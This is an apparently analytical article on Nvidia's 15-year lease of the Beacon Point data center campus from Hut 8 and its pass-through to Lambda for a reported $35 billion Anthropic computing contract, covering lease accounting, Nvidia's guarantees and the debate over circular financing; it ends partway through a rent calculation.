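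Kress said on the call that lenders usually want a customer to commit to a data center's whole capacity long-term before they finance it, while neoclouds would rather serve many customers on shorter contracts. A tenant with Nvidia's credit removes the conflict because lenders can rely on Nvidia for the rent, however long the computing contracts last.

Weak credit explains why a neocloud needed help, but it did not require Nvidia to hold the lease. At River Bend, Google's backstop for Fluidstack was enough for Hut 8 to borrow at almost the same interest rate. Nvidia had also guaranteed some AI clouds' data center leases by late July, with a maximum exposure of $3.5 billion, according to Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*.

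Nvidia may have taken the lease itself because of timing, since a company can guarantee a lease only once there is a tenant. Nvidia reportedly signed for the first phase almost four months before the contract between Lambda and Anthropic became public. If it had not yet chosen a cloud company in May, taking the lease itself was the way to get the site before somebody else did. This is a guess, because no report gives the order of the talks, but it fits Huang's remark about securing sites years ahead.

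Holding the lease also helps if the cloud company fails. A leaseholder already has the right to use the building and can look for a replacement as soon as the failed company leaves. A guarantor may owe the rent without having that right, unless its contract provides for it.

### Keeping rival chips out

The large cloud companies are Nvidia's biggest customers, but several also compete with it by designing their own AI chips. Nvidia therefore has good reason to help other buyers grow. Kress made this point when she described a "massive market" of customers who have no interest in designing chips. Nvidia groups neoclouds, industrial companies and other enterprises into one segment, which had $40 billion of revenue in the quarter to July, against $49 billion from the large cloud companies. The segment's revenue was growing almost twice as fast as the large cloud companies' from one quarter to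 the next.

Google has been using its credit in a similar way. According to The Next Web, it guaranteed $44 billion of payments on data centers it does not own, up from $6.5 billion nine months earlier, while promoting its own chips against Nvidia's. Nvidia's guarantees for AI clouds were much smaller, at $3.5 billion. Hut 8 had already leased River Bend with Google's support, so a second Google-backed tenant at Beacon Point was a realistic possibility, though it is unknown whether Google wanted the site.

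Nvidia supports the Ohio campus on the condition that it host only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions. At Beacon Point, Nvidia would have little need to ask Hut 8 for that condition, because the tenant supplies the computers. If Nvidia hands the lease over to a cloud company, it can write the same condition into its contract with that company.

This motive only partly fits Anthropic, the reported user of the first phase, because Anthropic has other options. On the August call, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both designing their own chips, and asked why Nvidia would invest in companies that might compete with it. Huang answered that he was completely confident they would remain customers, partly because Nvidia's systems run in every cloud and handle every stage of AI work. A chief executive would be expected to say this, but the answer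 also suggests what the lease is for. Anthropic can choose between chips, and about 350 MW of ready space tied to Nvidia's chips makes them easier to choose.

This explanation best accounts for Nvidia's willingness to take on so much rent. A bank or an insurer could also back a neocloud with its credit, but neither would earn billions from the choice of chip. This is an inference from Nvidia's incentives and the Ohio terms, since nobody has reported what Nvidia's executives discussed before signing.

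### Choosing the cloud company

Nvidia can also decide which cloud company gets the space. It reportedly picked Lambda, in which it has invested. That is slightly at odds with Kress's description of Nvidia as "a neutral partner" to neoclouds and to governments building their own AI, since many other neoclouds would presumably also have wanted 352 MW with the rent already arranged.

Nvidia probably did not take the lease to gain this power, because it already had much of it. As the only maker of its chips, Nvidia decides who gets them first when they are short. Choosing the occupant probably matters more as protection, because Nvidia has promised 15 years of rent and needs an occupant that can pay. Lambda came with a customer worth $35 billion.

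### A showcase, or space for Nvidia's own work

Nvidia's July comment on the lease, the closest it has come to giving a reason for Beacon Point itself, was about DSX. A working gigawatt campus would help sell the design, but Nvidia doesn't have to rent a building to have a showcase. Kress said neoclouds were already using DSX designs to open sites faster, and the Ohio campus will use DSX too. Promoting DSX therefore looks like a benefit of the lease rather than Nvidia's reason for taking on a $19.6 billion obligation.

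Nvidia could also use the campus for its own work. It develops AI models and self-driving software, tests its chips at large scale, and rents a lot of computing power to do so. In July, according to Rajan and Mukherjee, Hut 8 said the tenant would install computing equipment for large-scale AI training and operations, which suggests the tenant planned to use the site itself.

Kress's written comments suggest that Nvidia did not lease Beacon Point mainly for its own use. They describe data center leases of up to 20 years that support Nvidia's research, and separately mention 15-year leases that Nvidia expects to reassign. If Beacon Point is in the 15-year group, Nvidia's own work is at most a fallback use for the campus. That fallback is still useful because the reported contract with Lambda covers only about half of the campus. Nvidia already rents computing for its engineers, so it could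 absorb some unused space, though probably not hundreds of megawatts at once.

### Other ways Nvidia supports its customers

Nvidia could have helped a neocloud in several other ways, all of which it has used elsewhere. These options differ mainly in what Nvidia owes when demand for AI computing falls.

*Equity stakes* are the simplest. Nvidia buys shares in a customer, which can spend the money on growth. When it announced the Ohio deal, Nvidia (2026) also promised to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, which will build and own that campus. If demand falls, the shares lose value and Nvidia has no right to be repaid, but it owes nothing more. Kress said on the August call that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers. An equity stake gives a landlord little protection, however, because a neocloud that raises cash today may still be unable to pay rent in year 12.

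A *guarantee* directly addresses that worry. In Ohio, OpenAI will lease 4.25 gigawatts for 20 years, and Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, writes that the guarantee covers the value of the data centers and not OpenAI's rent. Nvidia describes broader support, which includes defined portions of the lease and power payments and a *residual-value* commitment, a promise to make up the difference if the site is later worth less than an agreed amount. Nvidia's account is the safer one to follow because Nvidia signed the agreement.

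The guarantee takes effect in stages as buildings enter service between 2028 and 2030, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent. Kress said in November that the guarantee applies only once arrangements for financing, land, power and computer purchases are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Nvidia owes nothing under the guarantee if the project stalls before then.

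Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio is worth at most $25 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity over 20 years, and the committed rent at Beacon Point is about $28 billion per gigawatt over 15 years. Nvidia may never have to pay anything under the guarantee, but it owes all of the Beacon Point rent once the buildings are ready and has to recover that money from someone else.

A *promise to buy unsold capacity* protects a neocloud's income instead of its landlord's. Nvidia guarantees the neocloud a minimum revenue from part of a data center, and in return gets a share of any revenue above that minimum. Suppose the minimum is $400 million a year. If outside customers pay only $300 million, Nvidia pays the other $100 million and can use the spare computing capacity. If they pay $900 million, Nvidia gets an agreed percentage of the extra $500 million. These figures are hypothetical because Nvidia has not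 published the terms of individual contracts.

Kress said that this arrangement pays Nvidia twice, once for the chips and again in rental income. It also requires Nvidia to buy computing just when nobody else wants it. Hudson Labs' *Key Changes and Red Flags*, a comparison of Nvidia's quarterly filings, lists this as a new risk. It puts Nvidia's total commitments under cloud service agreements at $29 billion in July 2026, but this includes computing for Nvidia's own research, so the amount that depends on other companies' sales is smaller.

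When Nvidia *rents back its own chips*, it guarantees a neocloud's income even more directly. In 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay Lambda about $1.3 billion to rent 10,000 Nvidia GPUs for four years, and $200 million to rent another 8,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia signs $1.5 billion deal with cloud startup Lambda*, which cites The Information. The larger contract costs about $3.70 per GPU per hour. If demand falls, Nvidia still owes Lambda the full amount, but its engineers can use the computing. The two contracts together are worth less than 8% of the committed rent at Beacon Point.

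| Form of support | Example | What Nvidia owes if demand falls |
|---|---|---|
| Equity stake | $1.5 billion in SB Energy | Nothing more, but its shares lose value |
| Guarantee of another company's lease | Up to $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio campus | Part of the lease and power payments if OpenAI stops paying, and possibly a payment for the site's lost value |
| Promise to buy unsold capacity | Part of $29 billion in cloud agreements | The price of the unsold computing, up to the agreed minimum |
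| Renting back its own chips | $1.5 billion to Lambda | The full rent for the chips |
| Holding the lease | $19.6 billion at Beacon Point | The full rent for the building, less whatever an occupant pays |

Holding the lease gives Nvidia the most control over the building, but it also brings the longest firm obligation of the five and the least useful asset in a downturn. Nvidia can run its own software on unsold computing capacity, while an empty data hall needs billions of dollars of chips before anyone can use it, though Nvidia is the company best placed to supply them.

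### Whether Beacon Point is an exception

Nvidia had rented data centers before. In February 2026, CoinCentral's *Nvidia (NVDA) Stock; Slight Dip Amid 16-Year Data Center Lease Plans* covered plans for a 16-year lease. TradingView's *Key facts* mentions $3.8 billion of *junk bonds* (bonds rated below investment grade) to finance a data center that Nvidia was set to lease. The two accounts probably describe the same building. If Nvidia wanted it for research, it was an ordinary lease for the company's own computing needs, not a precedent for renting a campus on behalf of a customer.

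Support for customers' buildings became common later in the year. On the August call, Kress said Nvidia would also provide credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts of computing for a second leading AI developer, which she did not name. If that developer is Anthropic, Beacon Point may be part of the 2 gigawatts. At the end of October, Dina (2026) reported in *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of debt for a data center the neocloud Nscale was planning for Anthropic. Anthropic could walk away if the funding missed a deadline, which shows how much a neocloud's project can depend on a stronger company's credit.

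Nvidia has said that it will back only exceptional sites while most customers keep finding their own. Ohio, Beacon Point and the unnamed developer's computing already total 6 to 7 gigawatts, depending on whether they overlap. Kress expected all of Nvidia's neocloud partners to have a combined 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026. She also said that the AI developers Nvidia expected to support with its balance sheet would account for roughly a quarter of its business in the next fiscal year. That is too large a share to call exceptional, although most of Nvidia's sales would still go to companies that don't need such support.

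Taking a lease to pass it on is much rarer. Beacon Point is the only large case publicly identified, and the leases Kress mentioned in August may be its two phases. Nvidia is also trying to get other companies to provide the money. In August it announced partnerships with six large investment firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. If that money arrives on good terms, Nvidia will have less reason to sign leases itself.

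A change of leadership may push in the same direction. Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned on November 12 and that Kress had become interim chief executive. She had challenged some of his bets, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026). The company had cut its planned support for the Ohio campus from $250 billion to $120 billion before settling on the $105 billion cap. Five days after Huang left, Kress told analysts that Nvidia was taking "a very strong look" at which companies it would help finance.

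She also said that Nvidia was not pulling back from financing AI, and in August she defended the policy in much the same terms as Huang. Her caution seems more likely to affect the size of future deals and the choice of partners than to end such deals. It comes too late to affect Beacon Point, because Nvidia signed those leases under Huang and would need Hut 8's agreement to get out of them.

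## Who will use the computers: Lambda and Anthropic

Anthropic is the only company reported so far to have agreed to use computers at Beacon Point. On August 31, 2026, unnamed sources disclosed its contract with Lambda, worth about $35 billion over six years. Anthropic has since disclosed a Lambda contract of almost exactly that size in filings for its stock market listing. According to the filings, Lambda had missed a deadline and Anthropic could cancel the contract.

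### Lambda and its investors

Lambda, a San Jose company, rents out computing on Nvidia chips. Sacra's *Lambda hosts 18,000 GPUs for NVIDIA* describes Lambda's move from flexible, self-service rental toward reserving large blocks of GPUs for one customer over several years. The Anthropic contract is a far bigger step in that direction and would bring in about $5.8 billion a year, more than 15 times what Nvidia agreed in 2025 to pay to rent its own chips back from Lambda.

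Nvidia is also a shareholder in Lambda. It joined a $480 million funding round in February 2025, according to The Energy Mag, though reports of the Anthropic deal don't give the size of its stake. Lambda raised more than $1.5 billion that November, 金融界 reported, and in August 2026 it was in talks to raise up to $3 billion more. *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia* (Kitson, 2026) notes that Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic.

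### The chain of contracts

Hut 8 owns the building and leases it to Nvidia. Lambda buys Nvidia chips, installs them there and runs them, and Anthropic pays Lambda for the computing.

| Seller and buyer | What the buyer gets | Price | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut 8 to Nvidia | A building with power and cooling | $9.8 billion per phase | 15 years |
| Nvidia to Lambda | Use of the building | Unknown | Unknown |
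| Nvidia to Lambda | Chips and related equipment | Unknown | A purchase |
| Lambda to Anthropic | Working computers | About $35 billion | 6 years |

Anthropic would use the computers remotely, while Lambda keeps them running and replaces failed parts. As far as anyone has reported, Anthropic owes nothing to Hut 8 or Nvidia for this capacity. If Lambda fails to deliver, Anthropic's claim is against Lambda.

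Less is known about Nvidia and Lambda's agreement for the building than about any other part of the chain. Kitson, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes only that Lambda will pay Nvidia an unknown amount. If Nvidia charged Lambda no more than its own rent, Lambda would pay an average of about $568 million a year for one phase over the first six years. A 20% markup would add about $114 million a year, or 2% of Lambda's income from Anthropic. Lambda could easily afford that, so the length of the agreement probably matters more than the price.

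Nvidia seems more likely to charge Lambda a fixed rent than to take a share of its revenue. The Next Web reported on September 1 that Nvidia had just paused a revenue-sharing program for cloud companies because of internal antitrust concerns.

### The deadline that Lambda missed

Anthropic started the process of selling its shares to the public by filing its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, and amended the filing a week later. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *Anthropic, Amended* that the new version makes $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment depend on Lambda obtaining a lease for the building.

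Anthropic amended the filing again on November 10. According to 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in this version that it had the right to cancel the $34.9 billion contract because Lambda had missed a deadline. It added that it did not currently intend to do so.

The two accounts differ on what Lambda had to do. Cape Fear Advisors mentions a lease, while 金融界 writes that Lambda failed to finish building the data center in time. The lease is more plausible, because Hut 8 is constructing the building and never planned to deliver the first hall before the third quarter of 2027. Anthropic is unlikely to have signed a contract in the summer of 2026 that required a finished data center by that November.

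If the deadline was for the lease, Lambda did not secure the right to use the building on time and may still have lacked it on November 10. In that case, the terms between Nvidia and Lambda could be unknown partly because the two companies had not settled them. Lambda might instead have signed late, with Anthropic not yet having waived its right to cancel.

Nobody has reported a reason for the delay. Nvidia owes 15 years of rent on the building, so it might want more security from a startup that will occupy it. Landlords usually have to approve a sublease, and Hut 8's bondholders may have a say. The Texas audit, which began in August, could also have made Lambda reluctant to commit to paying rent from a fixed date.

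Huang left Nvidia two days after the second amendment, and Kress then promised to look more closely at which companies Nvidia would help finance. Nvidia had already signed its own leases, but if it had not yet signed the agreement with Lambda, Kress could still change the terms or choose another occupant.

Anthropic has good reason not to cancel. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable long-term capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Canceling would leave it with less long-term capacity just when it wants to replace those contracts. Anthropic could still use its right to cancel to ask for a lower price or to leave for a better offer. It is unclear whether that right disappears once Lambda has its lease.

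The filings confirm the reported buyer, seller and price, but these accounts of them do not identify the site. Only newspaper sources link the contract to Beacon Point, although the match between $34.9 billion and $35 billion leaves little doubt that it is the same one.

### One phase or both

Most reports, including The Energy Mag's, put the contract at about 350 MW, almost exactly the capacity of one phase of Beacon Point. Reuters' source confirmed that figure. But *앤트로픽, 美 데이터센터 47조원 계약…700㎿ 확보* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the Wall Street Journal's story, reports 700 MW, almost exactly the capacity of both phases.

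Anthropic's deal with Nscale in West Virginia also runs for six years, and 정 gives its capacity as 460 MW. Forkast describes a third six-year deal, with Volta Infra in Norway, for 133 MW of Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware.

| Contract | Total price | Capacity | Price per megawatt per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda, if it covers one phase | $35 billion | 350 MW | $16.7 million |
| Lambda, if it covers both phases | $35 billion | 700 MW | $8.3 million |
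| Nscale | $45 billion | 460 MW | $16.3 million |
| Volta Infra | $10 billion | 133 MW | $12.5 million |

At 350 MW, Lambda's price per megawatt is within 3% of Nscale's. At 700 MW, it would be about half of Nscale's and a third below Volta's. The comparison is rough because the Nscale and Volta figures could be utility capacity rather than IT capacity. If so, Nscale and Volta charge even more per megawatt of IT capacity, and Lambda's price at 700 MW would be even lower relative to theirs.

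The price per chip also suggests that the contract covers only one phase. One phase should hold roughly 100,000 to 125,000 GPUs, so Anthropic would pay about $5.30 to $6.70 per GPU per hour. If the contract covered both phases, the price would be only $2.70 to $3.30. That would be surprisingly low, since Nvidia agreed in 2025 to pay Lambda about $3.70 for an earlier generation of much less powerful chips.

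The contract therefore almost certainly covers about 350 MW. The 700 MW figure probably comes from the 704 MW of capacity that Nvidia leases at the campus.

The reports don't specify which phase Anthropic would use. The first is the natural choice, since it opens about nine months earlier and Anthropic needs computing soon. The expected payments fit either phase. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic expects to pay about $4.3 billion by September 2027 on all of its conditional or cancelable commitments combined. Lambda can therefore receive at most 12% of what Anthropic would pay it by then.

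No company has been publicly linked to phase two. The Energy Mag points out that Anthropic could eventually take more of the campus. The first hall of phase two is not due until the second quarter of 2028, so Nvidia still has time to find an occupant, and a customer that signs later would know more about which chips will be available.

### Where the $35 billion goes

Rent would take roughly a tenth of Anthropic's payments if the contract covers one phase, and about a fifth if it covers both. Most of the rest has to go toward the chips.

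Neither company has published a breakdown, so the table gives a rough one. Filling 352 MW would cost Lambda $12.4 billion to $16.6 billion if Nvidia's sales per gigawatt match what it expects from its Ohio campus. The table assumes that Lambda borrows all of that at 9% and repays it in equal amounts over six years, that Nvidia passes on the rent at cost, and that Lambda pays for electricity, with the site drawing its full 500 MW at $50 per megawatt-hour.

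| Over six years | Amount | Share of $35 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Rent on one phase | $3.4 billion | 10% |
| Electricity | $1.3 billion | 4% |
| Nvidia equipment | $12.4–16.6 billion | 35–47% |
| Interest on the equipment loan | $4.2–5.6 billion | 12–16% |
| Everything else, including Lambda's profit | $8.1–13.7 billion | 23–39% |

"Everything else" includes staff, repairs, insurance, property taxes and any equipment that Nvidia does not supply. Lambda would still own the chips at the end. The margin looks generous, but Lambda takes on a large debt for one customer and one building. The chips' cost could also fall well outside this range. Nvidia sets the chips' price, so it could take some of the margin.

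These proportions help explain why companies compete so hard for buildings that will be ready soon. Each month that one phase stands idle delays about $44 million in rent to Hut 8 and about $486 million in payments from Anthropic to Lambda. If Lambda had already bought the chips, it would also be paying interest on them while they lost value. Lambda could therefore reasonably pay much higher rent to open a few months earlier.

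### How Lambda could pay for the chips

Lambda does not have the $12 billion to $17 billion that the equipment would cost. Even if its latest talks brought in the full $3 billion, that would cover at most a quarter of the cost, so Lambda has to borrow or find another company to own the chips.

Lambda recently did this on a smaller scale, raising about $1 billion of private debt for Nvidia chips that Microsoft will lease (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal*). Such a loan relies on the customer's credit, much as Hut 8's bonds do. For Beacon Point, Lambda would need 12 to 17 times as much.

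Anthropic is also less certain to pay than Microsoft, which has one of the strongest credit ratings of any company. Anthropic's payments to Lambda would average about $1.5 billion a quarter, which looks affordable next to its revenue of nearly $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a figure from Cape Fear Advisors. But Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, and it has many other commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) found $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in the company's November filing. The Lambda contract is less than 4% of that total, and a lender has to judge whether Anthropic can keep growing fast enough to pay for all of it.

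Borrowing may also have become harder during the fall. On October 25, Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. His company SpaceX also sells computing and could benefit if neoclouds failed, so the claim needs some caution. Anthropic's amended filing is better evidence of the risk. In it, Anthropic warns investors that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing or credit support to buy chips, and that Anthropic may get its capacity late or not at all if they can't get it.

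Without a lease, Lambda would find it harder to get a loan. A lender would want assurance that the chips will have a building with power and that Anthropic cannot cancel, and Lambda can offer neither until it secures the lease and Anthropic's right to cancel lapses. The size of the loan is less of an obstacle, because Lambda could borrow for each hall as it opens. If the six halls of one phase are the same size, each needs about $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion of Nvidia equipment.

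### Six years of computing and 15 years of rent

If Anthropic's six-year commitment begins when phase one opens in the third quarter of 2027, it will end in 2033. Nvidia's lease on that phase runs until 2042. The rent for the remaining nine years comes to $6.4 billion, almost twice the rent for the six years Anthropic has agreed to cover.

The gap is larger for the whole campus. Nvidia has committed to pay $19.6 billion in rent, of which $3.4 billion, or 17%, is due on one phase during Anthropic's contract. Of the other $16.2 billion, $6.4 billion is for the later years of that phase and $9.8 billion is for the phase with no known user.

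Six years is a natural length for a computing contract because much better chips will be available by then, and Anthropic will not want to be tied to the old ones. The building lasts much longer, and Hut 8's lenders need most of the 15-year lease to get their money back. A company between Hut 8 and Anthropic therefore has to bear the risk of not finding a customer for the remaining nine years.

The Energy Mag notes that the companies have not disclosed who would have to find the next customer after Anthropic's contract ends. It would be Nvidia if Lambda's agreement with Nvidia lasts only six years, and Lambda if it lasts 15. Even with a 15-year agreement, Nvidia would probably still owe Hut 8 the rent if Lambda could not pay. If Anthropic has an option to extend its contract, it may not use it.

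Lambda could close the gap by saving part of Anthropic's payments. If the savings earned 6% a year, it would need to save about $685 million a year for six years to pay the rent from year 7 to year 15. That is 12% of what Anthropic would pay, and the margin in the breakdown above could probably cover it. But a fast-growing company would rather spend the money on more chips, so Lambda is unlikely to save that much unless Nvidia or a lender requires it.

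Lambda could also keep earning money from the old chips. By 2033 it should have paid off the equipment loan, if it borrowed on terms like those in the example. In the seventh year, rent would cost about $629 million and electricity at full load about $219 million, together less than 15% of Anthropic's yearly payment. Lambda could therefore cut the price by about 85%, to between $0.80 and $1 per GPU per hour, and still cover rent and power, though not staff or repairs. But newer chips may by then do so much more work with the same electricity that few customers want the old ones even at that price. Filling the building with new chips would then require another multibillion-dollar purchase and another customer willing to support it.

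## Nvidia's exposure and the dispute over circular financing

Nvidia can easily afford the rent at Beacon Point, which would total $19.6 billion over 15 years. It earned about four times that in operating income in a single quarter this fall. The dispute is over whether Nvidia should use its credit to back companies that then buy its chips. Critics call this *circular financing*, in which a supplier funds or guarantees its own customers.

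### A $20 billion line in Nvidia's accounts

In its report for the quarter that ended July 26, 2026, Nvidia lists $20 billion of "data center leases not commenced for third party". These are the 15-year leases that Kress said the company expected to reassign. Nvidia rounds to the nearest billion, so the total matches Beacon Point's $19.6 billion. Hut 8 announced the second lease six days before the quarter ended, so the total could include both leases.

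The yearly payments match too. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* breaks the $20 billion down by fiscal year (Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January). The right-hand column below is an estimate for Beacon Point, assuming that Hut 8 meets its delivery dates and that Nvidia pays full rent on each phase from the day the first hall in that phase opens.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Leases that Nvidia expects to reassign | Estimated Beacon Point rent |
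|---|---|---|
| 2028 | None shown | $0.2–0.3 billion |
| 2029 | $1 billion | $0.8–1.0 billion |
| 2030 | $1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2031 | $1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2032 and later | $17 billion | $16.1–16.4 billion |
| Total | $20 billion | $19.6 billion |

Only the last period doesn't match, and that difference would probably disappear if the halls opened one by one, because more of the rent would then fall in later years. Nvidia does not name the site, but another set of leases with the same length, starting years and total would be quite a coincidence. The filing is the best evidence from either company that Nvidia is the tenant. If the $20 billion includes Beacon Point, other leases make up less than $1 billion of it.

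### When a lease reaches the balance sheet

Under American accounting rules, a tenant puts a lease on its balance sheet when the landlord makes the space available, not when the two sides sign. Until then, a large lease appears only in the notes to the accounts. If Hut 8 is on time, the first phase should appear on Nvidia's balance sheet in the third quarter of 2027 and the second in 2028.

Nvidia would then record a liability equal to the discounted value of the rent, including the fixed 3% increases, and an asset of about the same size for its right to use the building. The liability would exclude rent for the renewal periods unless Nvidia is reasonably certain to renew, so the $50.2 billion maximum would not appear in its accounts.

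The discount rate is normally close to what the tenant would pay to borrow. Nvidia's notes due in 2036 cost it about 5% a year. At that rate, the two leases would add about $13.2 billion to its liabilities, which were $91.3 billion in July.

The accounting then depends on how Nvidia passes the space on. If Nvidia subleases it, Nvidia keeps the whole liability and records the occupant's rent as income. An assignment could take the lease off its books. If Nvidia still had to pay when the new tenant didn't, it would have a guarantee instead, which companies record at an estimated value that can be far below the maximum payment. In July, Nvidia valued its $3.5 billion of guarantees for AI clouds at an insignificant amount. A fall in the $20 billion line would therefore not prove that Nvidia no longer carried the risk.

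### Nvidia's other obligations and its cash

Beacon Point is a small part of what Nvidia has promised to pay, or might have to pay.

| Obligation | Amount in the August filing |
|---|---|
| Leases already begun | $3.0 billion due by January 2031, and more after that |
| Leases not yet begun, for Nvidia's own work | $25 billion |
| Leases not yet begun, to be reassigned | $20 billion |
| Promises to buy AI clouds' unsold capacity | $36 billion |
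| Cloud computing for Nvidia's own research | $29 billion |
| Guarantees, including the Ohio campus | $108.5 billion |
| Chip components and manufacturing capacity | $279 billion |

Nvidia's lease commitments come to at least $48 billion, of which $45 billion is for buildings it cannot use yet. Its promises to buy unsold computing capacity are separate from the $29 billion for its own research, and they shrink as other customers buy that capacity.

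Two of these figures had grown by November. The guarantees reached $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) put supply commitments at $390 billion and all commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Commitments other than supply were therefore $150 billion, compared with $143 billion in July. If both totals cover the same items, the lease commitments probably changed little over the quarter.

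Nvidia had paid nothing under the guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). This is only mildly reassuring, because the Ohio guarantees make up most of the total and the first of them is not expected to take effect until fiscal 2029.

In July, Nvidia had $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities it could easily sell, and $33.4 billion of debt. Its free cash flow, the money left after running the business and buying equipment, was $69.9 billion over six months, a yearly rate of about $140 billion. It fell from $48.6 billion in the first quarter to $21.3 billion in the second, when Nvidia paid more tax and waited longer for customers to pay.

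Nvidia's profits have kept rising. Its operating income was $130.4 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026 and $77.5 billion in the quarter to October 25 (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). At that quarter's pace, Nvidia earns enough to cover the first full year's rent on both phases in about 30 hours, and all 15 years of rent in 23 days. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter, well above the total it would owe Hut 8 over the base terms.

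### The case against circular financing

Nvidia has invested in Lambda, sells it chips and reportedly holds the lease on the building where those chips will go. Because the lease relies on Nvidia's credit rather than Lambda's, Hut 8 could borrow the money to build, and Lambda has somewhere to install billions of dollars of Nvidia equipment. Nvidia will record the sale of that equipment soon after delivery but will owe rent until 2042.

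An investor could not tell from the sales alone how much of the demand depended on Nvidia's own credit. Nvidia's profits are similarly hard to interpret because they include gains on its shareholdings, which added $23.7 billion in the first half of the fiscal year, about a sixth of pre-tax income. Not all of those shares are in customers, but when an AI company's valuation rises because it has secured more Nvidia chips, Nvidia can profit from both the chips and the shares.

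The timing of any loss matters even more, because Nvidia would have to cover an occupant's rent mainly if demand for AI computing fell, when its chip sales and the value of its shareholdings would be falling too. A bank that lent to Lambda would also lose money, but it would not lose its main business at the same time. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent heavily to young phone and internet companies, and when those customers failed around 2001, the lenders lost both the loans and the orders.

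Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, said investors still worried about circular financing because a growing share of capital was going to future AI customers and their data centers, according to 财联社's *英伟达五年期CDS创纪录狂飙，AI循环融资担忧彻底引爆？* (2026). But he also thought Nvidia's investments had strengthened confidence in the long-term build-out. Sal Naro, chief investment officer of Coherence Credit Strategies, was harsher, objecting to opaque off-balance-sheet deals and warning that they could lead to lower credit ratings.

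Naro's complaint only partly fits Beacon Point. The lease is off Nvidia's balance sheet because the building is not ready, and accounting rules treat every tenant this way. The notes to Nvidia's accounts appear to show how much rent it may owe and when. But Nvidia has not disclosed the site, the landlord or its terms with Lambda, so investors cannot judge who will reimburse the rent.

The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) put Nvidia's total support for its customers at $581 billion, counting supply commitments, guarantees, leases and shareholdings. He also noted that customers were taking 60 days to pay on average, up from 45 a quarter earlier, and that sales to the largest cloud companies were growing more slowly than sales to everyone else. He concluded that Nvidia was funding the buyers who made up for this slower growth.

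Nearly half of his $581 billion figure appears to be the $279 billion that Nvidia has promised its own suppliers, which is not customer financing. Nvidia attributes the slower payments to longer terms for certain investment-grade customers. If so, the delay mostly reflects credit to strong companies rather than struggling neoclouds.

Nvidia's $390 billion in supply commitments, about 20 times the rent at Beacon Point, do make a downturn more dangerous for the company, however. Nvidia is ordering components years ahead to meet demand that depends partly on its own support for customers. If those customers failed, it could be left with rent to pay and components it could not sell, although it can cancel or reschedule some of the orders.

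### How well Nvidia's replies hold up

Nvidia's main reply is that the demand is real and neoclouds lack only the credit to meet it, which is also the reason it gives for supporting them. On this view, the lease lets Lambda serve a customer that already exists.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue covered about 97% of its operating costs. In phase one, most of the money at the end of the chain of payments would therefore come from people and businesses that pay to use Claude, rather than from Anthropic's suppliers.

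But Nvidia has invested in Anthropic too, so Anthropic is not a complete outsider. Anthropic could also cancel the Lambda contract as of November. Phase two, which is half the campus, still has no publicly known user, so Nvidia's credit is the only support for that $9.8 billion of rent.

Another part of the defense is that the risk is small. Kress described Nvidia's investments in partners as low-risk and high-reward, according to Fortune (2026). For the Beacon Point rent, the figures above are consistent with that description. The full rent on both phases in year 7 would be about $1.26 billion. A company earning a tenth as much as Nvidia did in the October quarter could pay that with 4% of its operating income of $31 billion a year.

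The policy as a whole is a different matter. Adding October's guarantees to July's totals for the other two items, Nvidia has about $174 billion riding on other companies' data centers:

- $118 billion of guarantees
- $36 billion of promises to buy unsold capacity
- $20 billion of leases to be reassigned

Beacon Point accounts for about a ninth of the $174 billion total, which equals more than half a year of Nvidia's operating income at the October quarter's pace. The full amount could not fall due at once, because the payments run over as long as 20 years and much of the cover is not yet in force. But the customers all sell AI computing, so if one fails because demand is weak, others may follow.

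The critics' argument about demand is also much stronger for Nvidia as a whole than for Beacon Point alone. Equipment for phase one would bring in only about 3% of a year's revenue at the October quarter's pace, but Kress expected AI developers with Nvidia's support to provide roughly a quarter of its business in the next fiscal year. Many would have bought some chips without help, so a quarter is an upper limit on the demand that the support created, but even half that share would be large.

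Nvidia also argues that a powered building stays useful if its first occupant leaves. Kress wrote that the company would focus on sites that could "support multiple generations of NVIDIA compute". That seems right about the power connection, and some of the building should outlast the first chips. But Nvidia would have to find another occupant, and the price matters a great deal.

### If the user leaves after six years

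Suppose that Anthropic leaves phase one when its six-year contract ends, and that Lambda stops paying for the building. Nvidia would still owe Hut 8 nine years of rent. With a first-year rent of $527 million and 3% yearly rises, the sum for years 7 to 15 is:

$527 million × (1.03^15 − 1.03^6) / 0.03 = about $6.4 billion

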